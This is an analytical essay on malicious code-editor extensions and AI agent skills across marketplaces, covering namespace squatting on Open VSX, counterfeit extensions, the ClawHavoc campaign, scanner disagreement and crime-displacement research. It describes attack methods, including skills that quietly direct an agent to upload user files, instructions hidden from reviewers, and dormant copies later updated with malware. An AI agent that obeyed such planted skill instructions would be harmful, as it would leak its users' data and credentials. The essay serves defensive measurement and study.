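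The Open VSX copies are a clear case of removal lag. Koi doesn't date Microsoft's removals or TigerJack's uploads to Open VSX, so the length of the lag is unknown. It is also unclear whether TigerJack listed in both stores from the start or was displaced, adding Open VSX only after Microsoft acted.

TigerJack had two working extensions on Open VSX when it opened a new account in Microsoft's store, which had removed it. This doesn't fit Koi's description of malware migrating to less secure stores, where attackers don't need to evade detection like Microsoft's. TigerJack most likely returned because Microsoft's store reaches VS Code's own users and a new account took little effort to open.

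Other campaigns used both stores. TechRadar's *VSCode market struck by huge influx of malicious WhiteCobra extensions* describes 24 extensions across the two, which the attackers quickly replaced when they were removed. Boychenko (2026), in *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders*, reports two malicious colour themes that had thousands of installs across both stores and were linked to an earlier campaign called GlassWorm.

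### Who owns a name

An extension's identifier combines its publisher's name with its own, as in dkundel.vscode-npm-source. In Microsoft's store, whoever creates a publisher name controls who may publish under it. According to Open VSX's *Namespace Access*, creating a publisher name there, which Open VSX calls a namespace, gives the creator the right to publish under it but not ownership. To become the owner, someone has to make a public request on GitHub. Until then, the website marks the extensions as unverified and names the account that uploaded them.

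Open VSX used to let anyone publish in some namespaces. In December 2020, the Eclipse Foundation restricted publishing to each namespace's members because companies that relied on the store were worried about security (Eclipse Foundation, 2020).

Each system protects names only within its own store. A company that has used its name in Microsoft's store for ten years has no automatic claim to it on Open VSX, where the first person to register the name can publish under it. Open VSX has a reason to be lenient, because many authors never publish there and a special Open VSX account republishes some of their extensions for them. Requiring proof of ownership from Microsoft's system would shrink the catalogue and let a competitor decide who could publish.

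The gap became dangerous because Cursor, Windsurf and similar editors offer to import a new user's VS Code extensions. Pluto Security, which sells security for workplace computers, found that the editors read the extensions' identifiers and download whatever has the same identifiers on Open VSX, instead of copying the files already on the user's computer.

Pluto tested this with View Node Package, an extension with 115,573 installs in Microsoft's store whose author had never published it on Open VSX. Pluto's researchers registered the name there and uploaded a harmless stand-in. When they imported the original into Cursor, the editor installed the stand-in without warning. Another editor, Kiro, displayed a prompt about whether to trust the publisher of an extension with a seized name, but the prompt showed the familiar name and not the account that had taken it. Pluto's stand-in recorded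 288 downloads in six days. Pluto counts each download as a copy on someone else's machine, but some may have come from automated tools, and Pluto also found that publishers could easily inflate Open VSX's download counts.

Pluto found that throwaway accounts had copied 150 extensions from Microsoft's store to Open VSX under the same names, in a burst that began on June 29, 2026. None of the copies contained malicious code, but the publisher had changed many of them to run whenever the editor started. Editors update extensions automatically by default, so the publisher could have added a harmful version later. The 46 million installs in Pluto's report are for the original extensions, not the copies.

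Koi had warned of a related problem in November 2025, according to Cyberwarzone. The editors had inherited lists of recommended extensions from VS Code, and some of the listed names were unclaimed on Open VSX. Koi registered several of the names itself so that attackers could not. Cursor fixed its list on December 1, and Google removed 13 recommendations from its Antigravity editor later that month. After these fixes, anyone could still claim an unused name.

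### The 77 counterfeits

Between July 26 and August 1, 2026, 77 counterfeit extensions appeared on Open VSX, according to TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* (2026), which reports an investigation by Manifold Security. They copied the names and descriptions of real extensions in Microsoft's store, and their publisher names included AMD, Azure, LEGO Education and a US federal agency.

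The copies did nothing useful for the people who installed them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data*, they displayed a checkmark, offered one command that opened a message box, and sent data to a web domain registered 11 days before the first copy appeared. Fifty-eight sent little more than the computer's name. The other 19 also sent the username, the organisation that owned the open code project, and details from the systems that automatically build and test software. On some of those systems, the details included the full name of a private project.

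The publisher disclosed most of this in a "Telemetry" section in the 19 listings and promised there that the extension took no source code or passwords. Manifold checked the code and found that promise true. The publisher also claimed to collect only the names of the build system's settings, but the code sent their contents too. To find a problem, a reviewer comparing the description with the code would have had to notice that one discrepancy, because honest extensions commonly collect usage data.

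The code also reported whether a project's configuration file had caused the installation. Such files can make an editor or a build server install extensions by name, so the publisher could tell these automatic installations from those a person had chosen.

Of the cases in these two stores, this is the closest to regulatory arbitrage. The publisher could not have used AMD's name in Microsoft's store while AMD held it, so it needed a store where the name was free. This choice depended on the stores' naming rules and doesn't show that the publisher was looking for weak scanning. A stricter scanner on Open VSX might have let the 58 simplest copies through, since they did so little. Requiring proof from whoever owned the name in Microsoft's store would have stopped all 77.

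In August 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found that anyone could reuse the name of an extension removed from Microsoft's store, according to Securitricks' *Loophole allows threat actors to claim VS Code extension names* (2025).

Open VSX removed the 77 extensions by August 3, but copies already on developers' machines could remain there. *Open VSX Unblocks Extension IDs Used in Malware Campaign* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the store later took three of the names off its malicious list because the real publishers wanted to claim them. If another store had copied only the names, it would now be blocking an honest publisher unless it also copied the correction, in which case it would no longer recognise the old counterfeit by name. To avoid both mistakes, a list has to identify the exact file, or at least the version and the account that uploaded it.

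A more damaging counterfeit followed on October 29. Markovic reports that someone published a tampered version of Anthropic's extension for Claude Code, its programming agent, on Open VSX. The code added the attacker's key to those accepted for remote login to the user's computer. Cursor said the version was available in its extension marketplace for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. Nobody has reported a malicious version in Microsoft's store. The attacker may have preferred Open VSX, or may have been able to publish only there. TigerJack's extensions stayed up for months, so a single figure for how long malicious extensions last on Open VSX would mislead. A tampered version of a famous extension is more likely to attract attention than an obscure code formatter.

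### What case reports leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from security companies that sell protection against malicious extensions. Koi ends its TigerJack report by advertising a service that scans every extension store, so it benefits if readers believe that malware moves between stores and that the stores can't cope. Its facts may still be right, and anyone could have checked whether the extensions were still on Open VSX, but its claim that malware "simply" migrates goes well beyond those facts.

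The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) disputes Koi's download count for GlassWorm and its description of the malware as a worm, meaning a program that spreads by itself. The foundation runs the store that Koi criticised, so it has an interest in a lower count.

Researchers also write up the cases that seem most remarkable. A publisher that survives in a second store after Microsoft removes it gives them more to report than one that never reappears. Ten accurate reports of extensions that outlived a removal could therefore come from twenty removals or twenty thousand. Researchers rarely state how many extensions they examined without finding anything.

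Microsoft keeps a public list of the extensions it has removed, so a researcher could work out how often removed extensions later appear on Open VSX. The first step would be to check which ones Open VSX already listed on the day of removal and which arrived later, and to compare them with harmless extensions of similar age and popularity. The researcher could not rely on identifiers to match extensions, because one with the same name on Open VSX may be a copy uploaded by someone else.

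### ChatGPT plugins, GPTs and apps

Studies of chatbot add-ons have come closer to giving base rates, at least within a single store. OpenAI has also changed the form of ChatGPT's add-ons several times, so their history shows how one operator's review worked under different rules.

OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins in March 2023 and reviewed each one before listing it. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, first released in 2023) examined what the listed plugins could do to users and to one another, and found some that asked for sensitive login credentials. The paper's examples showed that reviewed plugins could be risky, but did not establish that any developer intended harm.

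In November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users could make by writing instructions, without programming. The GPT Store opened in January 2024, when users had already made more than 3 million GPTs, and OpenAI retired plugins that April. Builders had to confirm a name or a website to list a GPT. OpenAI combined automated and human review with reports from users. Its rules barred GPTs devoted to romantic companionship, but within days of the store's opening the news site Quartz found a number of "girlfriend" bots there.

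Two later studies measured how many GPTs broke the rules and got very different figures. *GPTracker* (Shen et al., 2025) collected 755,297 GPTs over eight months, used a language model to pick out suspicious ones, and reviewed these by hand. It identified 2,051 that served forbidden purposes, or about 0.3%. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez et al., 2025) tested 782 GPTs by sending them requests and judging the replies, and found that 58.7% of the GPTs broke OpenAI's policies.

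Both figures can be right, because the studies used different samples and different tests. Rodriguez and colleagues chose GPTs for romance, cybersecurity and schoolwork, where violations were likely, while Shen and colleagues started from every GPT they could collect. A GPT that advertises a legitimate purpose may also still answer a forbidden request. Rodriguez and colleagues found that much of the bad behaviour was already present in OpenAI's underlying models, and behaviour inherited from those models isn't evidence that builders chose a lenient store.

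The growth from a small catalogue of plugins to millions of GPTs is also weak evidence about leniency. People could make a GPT in minutes without the programmer a plugin required, so the numbers of honest and dishonest builders would both have grown even if OpenAI had reviewed every submission just as carefully. OpenAI also let builders share GPTs through a direct link, so any count of the store's listings leaves out builders who shared only that way.

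OpenAI opened a directory of ChatGPT apps in December 2025. Like the original plugins, these apps connect the chatbot to services that developers run, but they use the Model Context Protocol. OpenAI's current rules call the listed items plugins again and require daily scans of their servers, which the GPT Store's rules do not. The GPT studies predate this directory, so their rates don't apply to it. To measure how common harmful items are there, researchers would have to run the tools and watch where the data goes.

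## Evidence from agent skill marketplaces

Anyone can download and read a published agent skill, and in 2026 several teams examined tens of thousands of them at a time. The reported shares of malicious skills range from under 0.1% to nearly half, mostly because the teams and stores counted different things.

### Why flag rates do not rank the stores

Each store chose its own scanners, so the flag rates that Holzbauer and colleagues recorded in March 2026, from 46.8% on ClawHub down to 6.0% on SkillsDirectory, do not reliably rank the stores by how many bad actors they attract. ClawHub used VirusTotal and a language model, skills.sh used products from outside security companies, and SkillsDirectory applied fixed rules. A store that adds another scanner will usually report more flagged skills, even if its listings have not changed.

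Holzbauer and colleagues also ran two tools of their own choosing on both ClawHub and skills.sh: Cisco's open-source skill scanner and a classifier they built on OpenAI's GPT-5.3. The table gives the percentage of skills each tool flagged.

| Scanner | ClawHub | skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| The store's own scanners, combined | 46.8 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.3 classifier | 38.8 | 27.3 |
| Cisco's scanner | 16.7 | 14.0 |

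The stores' own scanners flag skills on ClawHub at twice the rate of skills on skills.sh, but with Cisco's scanner the rates differ by less than three percentage points. Part of the remaining difference is probably due to what the skills contain. On ClawHub, 44.1% of skills include at least one script, compared with 12% to 16% in the other collections, and scripts give scanners more to flag.

The scanners also disagreed about individual skills. Five of them checked the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh, and at least one flagged 8,402. Of those, 1,629 were flagged by exactly two scanners, 540 by three, 168 by four and only 33 by all five. If the scanners had been detecting the same thing with occasional errors, four or five of them would have flagged many of the same skills. Instead, the count falls by at least two-thirds with each additional scanner.

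The researchers compared 2,887 of the more serious cases, which both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 classifier had flagged, with the surrounding GitHub projects, and only 15 stayed suspicious. A language model read excerpts from each project and judged whether the skill fitted it. Two researchers checked a sample of 20 projects by hand. Eighteen were still online, and both researchers judged all 18 harmless. The comparison left out ClawHub, the store with the highest flag rate, because its skills have no surrounding GitHub project to read.

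ClawHub's operator has studied the scanners it uses. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, compared three of them on the 67,453 skills that were public on May 31, 2026. Some of the researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and others for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. VirusTotal, which mainly looks for known malware in the files, flagged 7.7% of the skills. A set of rules that looks for dangerous code flagged 6.6%. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which reads the instructions and assesses how much authority the skill takes, flagged 48.7%. At least one scanner flagged more than half of the skills, but all three flagged only 468 of them, or 0.69%.

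VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally labelled malicious, while SkillSpector had flagged only 14. SkillSpector's count is low because 192 of the skills had no SkillSpector result. It flagged all 14 of these skills that it assessed. Koc and colleagues conclude from the counts that the scanners specialise. That is reasonable as a general point, since the tools look at different things, but SkillSpector's low count is not evidence for it.

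Even the share of a store's skills that one scanner flags can change quickly. In March, VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned, but at the end of May it flagged 8.0% of those with a result. ClawHub's catalogue roughly quadrupled between those dates. This growth, the removal of skills and changes to the scanner could each explain part of the drop.

The number of flagged skills a publisher has is also a poor sign of bad intent. Hu, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Red Skills or Blue Skills?*, studied 26,502 ClawHub skills and found that the publishers with the most flagged skills tended to be those with the most skills. Many were companies with no ill intent. Holzbauer and colleagues found a similar pattern on skills.sh, where 46% of all GitHub projects contained at least one flagged skill, compared with 61% of the most-installed projects. A store that banned publishers for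 having many flagged skills would lose many of its largest honest publishers.

### Confirmed cases

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, called a skill malicious only if it did something harmful, such as collecting passwords or secretly sending data out, and the way it was written suggested intent rather than a mistake. This is a much stricter test than a scanner's flag. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp, two indexes of GitHub folders, and narrowed them to 4,287 candidates by searching for patterns seen in earlier attacks.

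Researchers ran each candidate for up to a minute in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords and recorded what it did. They saw suspicious behavior in 762 cases. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. Most of the others were harmless tools that handle sensitive things as part of their normal function, such as password managers and security-testing programs.

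The true number is higher, because some skills need more than a minute or more than one session to do harm. The researchers rechecked a sample of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If the sample is typical, that adds about 80 skills.

The researchers confirmed 157 malicious skills, 136 among 73,193 on skillsmp (0.19%) and 21 among 25,187 on skills.rest (0.08%). A single actor was behind 85 of them (54.1%), using one template to impersonate 85 brands. The researchers' label for this actor suggests that all its skills were on skillsmp. If so, without them skillsmp would have 51 malicious skills (0.07%), a slightly lower rate than skills.rest.

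Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, collected 134,934 skills from skills.sh, ClawHub and another marketplace, LobeHub, and checked them without running them. A small language model picked out the passages most likely to direct an agent's behaviour, and a stronger model judged those passages. Two researchers then read the 359 flagged skills. They agreed that 131 were malicious, 80 were hacking tools and 27 were false alarms, but could not settle the other 121.

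In this study, "malicious" meant harmful to the person installing the skill, their computer or the agent's proper working. A hacking tool did not count unless it attacked its own user. Of the 131 malicious skills, 49 were openly malicious, with words such as "stealer" in their titles, and the researchers suspect people published these as tests. The other 82 were disguised as ordinary tools.

An earlier count came from the security company Snyk, in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026). The researchers scanned every skill ClawHub had ever listed up to February 3, 2026, and confirmed 76 malicious ones by hand. They did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged.

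| Source | Marketplace and date | Who decided | Skills | Malicious | Share, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skillsmp, January 2026 | Researchers, after running the skill | 73,193 | 136 | 0.19 |
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest, January 2026 | Researchers, after running the skill | 25,187 | 21 | 0.08 |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, all skills up to February 3, 2026 | Researchers, by hand | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9 |
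| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub, May 31, 2026 | ClawHub's automated review | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31 |
| Etteib and colleagues | ClawHub, 2026 | Researchers, after reading the skill | 30,228 | 48 | 0.16 |
| Etteib and colleagues | LobeHub, 2026 | Researchers, after reading the skill | 102,194 | 83 | 0.08 |
| Etteib and colleagues | skills.sh, 2026 | Researchers, after reading the skill | 2,512 | 0 | 0 |

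The highest of the three figures for ClawHub is twelve times the lowest. The highest includes skills that ClawHub had already removed, while the other two cover what was listed when the researchers looked. ClawHub's own figure of 206 also includes skills that pose no direct danger to the person installing them. One was a browser tool that ClawHub refused to distribute because it promoted ways to get around websites' bot checks.

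Only Etteib and colleagues used the same method on several stores and had people confirm the results. They found that malicious skills were about twice as common on ClawHub as on LobeHub. They found none on skills.sh, but they checked only a small part of its catalogue. A sample that size would contain two malicious skills at LobeHub's rate and four at ClawHub's, so finding none could be luck. Attackers also upload malicious skills in batches, which makes small samples even less reliable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned all of ClawHub but only the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, and they warn that this makes the two hard to compare.

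Security companies' later counts are harder to interpret. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted for scanning, so they are not a sample of any one marketplace. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the security company Zenity found dozens of dangerous skill variants with millions of installs, including one family with 1.7 million downloads. Installs and downloads measure reach rather than the number of malicious skills, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that download counts can be inflated.

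*Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET saw a big rise in "suspicious and malicious" toolsets. Combining the two categories matters because they can differ greatly in size. On ClawHub at the end of May, the automated review labelled 25,504 skills suspicious and 206 malicious.

All of these counts miss whatever the scanners let through. Constantin (2026) reported in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that testers got a skill past several scanners.

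### ClawHavoc and the choice of ClawHub

ClawHavoc, which flooded ClawHub with malicious skills in early 2026, is the largest known campaign in any skill marketplace. The security company Koi, which named the campaign, first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 and later raised the number to 824, according to Koc and colleagues. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a later count by another security company, Antiy, of 1,184 malicious skills uploaded by twelve accounts.

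*SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats Cisco's estimate that more than 800 malicious skills made up about 20% of ClawHub. That implies a catalogue of about 4,000 skills, which matches what Snyk found at the start of February. By March 9, ClawHub listed 18,412 skills, and even Antiy's larger count of malicious skills would have been about 6% of that. The percentage therefore depends heavily on which week's catalogue size is used.

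Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and had two researchers verify each one. Most of them probably belong to the same wave. Of the 703, 607 looked ordinary but told the user or the agent to install a required extra program first, and that program was the malware. Two accounts published 569 of the skills. About a third of the 703 were aimed at cryptocurrency users.

Leniency alone does not seem to explain why attackers chose ClawHub. ClawHub did not require a review before publication at the time, but skills.sh did not even require publishers to sign in, and it listed more than four times as many skills. It may have been harder for a new skill to get noticed on skills.sh, which ranks skills by installs.

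ClawHub's audience was also attractive to attackers. In February 2026, VirusTotal described OpenClaw's ecosystem as the fastest-growing for personal AI agents. But Hu and colleagues found that a typical ClawHub skill had only 30 to 60 downloads and that fewer than one in ten passed 1,000. An attacker in such a store reaches many people by publishing many skills. At typical download numbers, 1,184 skills would collect between 35,000 and 71,000 downloads. This strategy works only if each extra upload takes almost no effort or money, so ClawHub's audience and its leniency would each have made the other more attractive to attackers.

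The access that ClawHub's skills get may matter as much. Pandey and colleagues found that 62% to 70% of ClawHub's skills carried some security risk, depending on their popularity, compared with 36% to 43% on skillsmp. They mainly measured how much a skill can do, regardless of its publisher's intent. A thief seeking cryptocurrency wallet keys gains more from each installation on a personal assistant that can run programs. The attackers often gave the fake extra program a name like "openclaw-agent", so they had at least tailored their work to OpenClaw's users.

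Researchers also searched ClawHub more thoroughly than other stores. Guo and colleagues started from public reports of malicious skills and looked for others by the same accounts, a method that favors stores people have already reported on. Meanwhile, the actor that impersonated 85 brands was active on skillsmp by January. OpenClaw's users probably attracted the ClawHavoc campaign, and the lack of review allowed it to grow so large. To show that the campaign's publishers chose ClawHub for its leniency, researchers would need to know whether those publishers had tried other stores, and no one has published that.

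### The same skill in more than one place

Holzbauer and colleagues combined the skills from their sources and dropped exact duplicates, which gives a rough idea of how much the marketplaces' catalogues overlap. None of the 17,611 skills from SkillsDirectory was identical to any of the 16,755 from ClawHub. Of the 125,928 skills from skills.sh, 13,697 (11%) duplicated skills from one of those two marketplaces. About a third of the skills the researchers found by searching GitHub directly were already in one of the marketplaces.

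Counting only exact duplicates understates the overlap. The figures also cover all skills, and the researchers did not report how many malicious skills appeared in two stores.

There is better evidence that malicious skills survive elsewhere after a store removes them. After ClawHub deleted some skills, Guo and colleagues recovered them from the saved history of the GitHub projects that had hosted them. They also searched mirrors, which are sites that copy ClawHub's catalogue. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 8 of the 76 malicious skills they identified were still on ClawHub when they published. They also found four skills they considered malicious in a GitHub project outside ClawHub, in folders with names such as "clawhub" and "whatsapp-mgv". After Liu and colleagues reported their 157 skills, the two indexes removed or delisted all of them, though delisting leaves the copy on GitHub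 in place.

The best-documented case of malicious skills remaining available after the original account was gone is from November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes an attacker who had been publishing "improved" versions of popular skills since July. By November 26 the original account was gone, but the security company AIR counted 487 public GitHub projects that still contained the malware. Of these, 413 were forks (copies of another account's project), and 20 belonged to real developers and had received the malware through a stolen access key. One of the malicious skills was still listed on skills.sh, where it had passed three security audits.

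This shows that removing one account did little to remove the malware. It doesn't show that the attacker moved to a more lenient store after losing the account, because AIR counted the copies at only one point in time, and most were forks that may have existed before then.

Attackers also copy other people's skills. Liu and colleagues found a 98.3% identical copy of a legitimate presentation-making skill, with three added lines that led the agent to upload the user's files to an outside server. The attackers that Zenity described cloned existing skills and later added code that steals passwords. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, attackers on ClawHub republished their own malicious skills under new names or from new accounts, and one of them produced more than 40 on the same pattern. These attackers stayed on the same marketplace, as the repeat offenders in Chrome's store did.

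*Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) examined skillsmp, which had more than 2 million listings after growing fourfold in six months. Developers mostly reuse skills by copying the text file and editing it, and registries do not track which skill came from which. A registry that removes a malicious skill therefore has no list of near-copies to check.

Related skills may be easier to find by the address they send stolen data to than by their names or text. Etteib and colleagues found five groups of skills, 19 in all, that contacted the same live, attacker-controlled domains despite having apparently unrelated authors. Their list gives each group's size and method but not the marketplaces involved.

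No study has followed the same malicious skill across agent marketplaces and recorded when each store listed and removed it. Liu and colleagues name cross-platform analysis as future work. Guo and colleagues have released their 703 verified skills, which provide much of the material for such a study. A researcher could search other stores for the same outside addresses and compare upload dates. That would show whether the accounts behind ClawHavoc had listed skills elsewhere before ClawHub, at the same time, or only after ClawHub began removing them.

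## What happened when one gatekeeper tightened its rules

Most of the counts so far compare stores at a single moment, so researchers can't tell whether an attacker switched to a lenient store or was always there. A change in one store's rules on a known date gives a better test of displacement, because researchers can compare what each store received before and after it.

### What the comparison needs

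Estimates of how much harmful activity moved between stores need to account for overall growth. Suppose store A receives 100 harmful submissions a month and store B receives 20. After A tightens its rules, A receives 40 and B receives 50. Without adjusting for growth, B's gain of 30 is half of A's loss of 60. But if harmless submissions to both stores grew by half over the same period, harmful ones would probably have grown too without the rule change, to 150 at A and 30 at B. Compared with those figures, A lost 110 and B gained 20, so only about 18% of the lost activity moved to B.

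This estimate needs counts at B from before the change, which are rare because researchers usually start counting in places that already have problems. The change can also be hard to date, since an operator may announce, test and enforce a rule months apart, and attackers may hear about it early.

### Spam after China tightened its domain rules

One of the clearest before-and-after studies is about domain names, the web addresses that spam emails link to. A single organisation, called a registry, controls each ending, such as .com or China's .cn, and companies called registrars sell the names to the public. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) examined what spammers did after the .cn registry and a large registrar each became stricter.

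For much of 2007 and 2008, a .cn domain name cost one yuan, or 10 to 15 US cents, and spammers bought them in bulk to use briefly and discard. On December 14, 2009, the registry began requiring paper documents and restricting registrations by individuals and by customers of non-Chinese registrars. The lowest price also rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

The researchers collected the addresses in three spam feeds from mid-November 2009 to mid-March 2010, along with a blacklist of spammers' domains. They looked up the registration dates of 1,000 randomly chosen advertised domains. New .cn registrations almost disappeared within days of the change. Spammers had rarely registered domains in Russia's .ru, but they registered a burst of them right after the change, and from mid-January they registered about as many as they once had in .cn. Registrations in .com, .net and .org stayed steady. The total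 volume of spam did not change.

The links in the spam changed much later than the registrations. Spammers kept advertising .cn sites for about six weeks, then replaced them with .ru sites within a week in late January. They had probably stockpiled cheap .cn names and were using them up. Anyone looking only at December's spam would have concluded that the new rules had no effect.

The study has several weaknesses. Much of the fall in .cn registrations came before the registry announced the rules on December 11, and Liu and colleagues suspect that some spammers had inside knowledge. The sample of 1,000 domains also averages fewer than ten a day over four months. The price and the paperwork changed together, so the data can't show whether spammers were avoiding the cost or the identity check. The researchers emphasise the cost because spammers moved to the next cheapest ending. They also tracked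 endings, not individual spammers, though different people are very unlikely to have taken up .ru in the same weeks at the same volume.

Their other case did track individual domains. In September 2010 eNom, a registrar that critics had accused of ignoring complaints, agreed to work with LegitScript, a company that identifies illegal online pharmacies. Spam had advertised 1,223 pharmacy sites with .com names registered through eNom. By late January 2011, eNom had suspended 825 of these names (67%) and 190 were still active. Another 57 had dropped out of the .com listings, and the owners had transferred 151 (12%) to other registrars. A hundred of the transfers went to one registrar, Realtime, over three days in October. The researchers think the pharmacy sales network behind them was moving its names before eNom could suspend them.

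This was a loss to the spammers, but some of it would have happened anyway, since 47% of the 13,063 pharmacy domains at other registrars also dropped out of the .com listings before they expired. eNom did not make most of its suspensions until December 22, three months after the agreement. An earlier study of one spam network had found that its domains stayed in use for less than six days on average, so many of the suspended names may have had little value left by then. eNom had also registered only 9% of the pharmacy domains.

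Displacement is easier with domain names than with agent marketplaces. Spammers reach victims by email, and a link ending in .ru works as well as one ending in .cn, so changing registry doesn't affect N, the number of people reached each day in the earlier formula for an attacker's gain. A publisher who leaves ClawHub, however, loses access to the people who browse it. The .cn result is therefore probably close to the most displacement a store could expect. A skill that spreads through links on social media, with the marketplace serving only as a place to download it, would be closer to the spam case.

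### How often ordinary crime moves

Criminologists have studied displacement for much longer, and they mostly find that crime doesn't simply move elsewhere. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making a particular crime harder or riskier to commit, for example by redesigning a station or checking the identity of people cashing cheques. They found 102 evaluations that allowed some check for displacement. Many of these checked in more than one way, for a total of over 570 checks.

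For criminologists, displacement includes a change in the crime or the method as well as a change of place. A burglar has been displaced if he switches to car theft, or if he stays on the same street but learns to pick the new locks. Criminologists also look for the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls in places or at times that the measure didn't cover. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results by type of displacement.

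| What could change | Checks | Displacement seen, % | Benefits spread, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23 | 37 |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26 | 16 |
| Target | 80 | 33 | 24 |
| Method | 49 | 22 | 12 |
| Time | 31 | 36 | 16 |
| All | 572 | 26 | 27 |

In 13 of the evaluations, the reviewers could compare how much crime moved to other places with how much the measure prevented. When crime moved, the amount was usually smaller than the amount prevented, so the measures were still worthwhile on average.

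These percentages are shares of checks, so they don't mean that 26% of crime moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and that the figures are only a general guide. Actual displacement may be higher, because offenders can move to a district that shares no data or to a crime that victims seldom report. Similarly, an attacker who switches from skills to tampering with ordinary software packages would disappear from every count of malicious skills.

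The centre's explanation of when crime moves suggests that attackers on agent marketplaces are more likely to move than most offenders. Offenders are more likely to move when they are committed and motivated by money, already know how to commit the alternative crime, and have the opportunity close by. Two accounts published most of the malicious ClawHub skills that Guo and colleagues verified, which suggests a few committed publishers rather than many opportunists. Another marketplace will accept the same folder of files, and submitting it takes minutes. By contrast, when police closed off streets in a London prostitution district, many of the women gave up the trade because it had only been an easy way to make money.

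Diffusion of benefits seems less likely online for a related reason. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, attribute it partly to offenders' uncertainty about how far the new risk extends. A thief who doesn't know which stations have new cameras may avoid them all, but a publisher of malicious software can read each store's rules or submit a harmless item to test them. Stores could preserve some of the uncertainty by keeping details of their checks secret, as the Eclipse Foundation does for part of the checks on its Open VSX store.

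### Open VSX after GlassWorm

In early 2026, Open VSX, the extension store that Cursor and similar code editors use, began checking extensions before publishing them. Unlike .cn, it was catching up with a stricter store. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Microsoft's store already scanned extensions on arrival and again soon after publication, and periodically rescanned its whole catalogue. If attackers had been choosing Open VSX for its weaker checks, they should have lost interest once the gap narrowed.

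Open VSX's operator added the checks after GlassWorm, a malware campaign that steals developers' passwords and cryptocurrency and uses stolen accounts to publish more infected extensions. teiss reports that it began on October 17, 2025, with seven malicious extensions on Open VSX, followed shortly by one in Microsoft's store, so the attackers were using both stores almost from the start. In its October update, the Eclipse Foundation said the campaign had used some publishing keys that developers had accidentally left in public code. It revoked the keys and declared the incident closed on October 21. By early December, more than 24 new malicious extensions had appeared across the two stores, according to ThaiCERT's *GlassWorm Returns with Over 24 Malicious Extensions Targeting Developers* (2025).

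The date of Open VSX's change is unclear. In October the Eclipse Foundation said that it would now scan extensions at publication. But when it announced the new checks early the next year, it said that Open VSX had until then relied mainly on investigating reports. It planned to monitor new extensions in February without blocking any, and to begin enforcement in March. A researcher could reasonably date the change to October, February or March, and because the waves of malware came close together, the choice could affect which ones count as before or after it.

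| Period | Reported GlassWorm extensions | Where | Open VSX's checks at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 on Open VSX, 1 in Microsoft's store | Mainly after reports |
| Early December 2025 | More than 24 | Both stores | Mainly after reports |
| January 31 to mid-March 2026 | At least 72 | Open VSX | Monitoring, with blocking planned from March |
| April 2026 | 73, of which 6 confirmed malicious | Open VSX | Blocking planned since March |
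| October 2026 | 2 | Both stores | Blocking planned since March |

The January to March figure comes from the security company Socket, and The Hacker News (2026) reported it in March. Socket also found the April extensions and the two colour themes that Boychenko described in October. The totals don't show the campaign shrinking when the checks began, but they are a rough guide. They depend on how hard Socket was looking, and they combine extensions that carried malware with others intended to carry it later.

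The attackers did change their methods. According to The Hacker News (2026), the 73 extensions in April were copies of real ones, and most did nothing harmful when Socket found them. The attackers could wait for people to install a copy and then add the harmful part in an update. Some updates listed another extension that the editor would install automatically. Others downloaded the malware from GitHub, which left little in the extension's own code for a scanner to find.

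Open VSX's checks compare names, look for known malicious code and search for passwords accidentally left in files, according to heise's *Bugs without bounty*. The name check would catch "esllint" posing as the popular tool "eslint". But one April extension copied the icon and description of a Turkish language pack, vscode-language-pack-tr, under the name turkish-language-pack, which isn't a misspelling of the original. The 77 counterfeits that Infosecurity Magazine reported in August arrived well after enforcement was due to begin.

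This would be a change of method in the criminologists' sense, without a change of store. The timing fits attackers adapting to Open VSX's checks, but it fits equally well with attackers responding to security companies, which had been publishing details of GlassWorm's methods since October. The store reacted quickly once it knew about the problem. SC Media's *GlassWorm attackers activate new ‘sleeper’ extensions on Open VSX* says that all 73 extensions, listed since the start of the month, were gone by the Monday after Socket's Saturday report.

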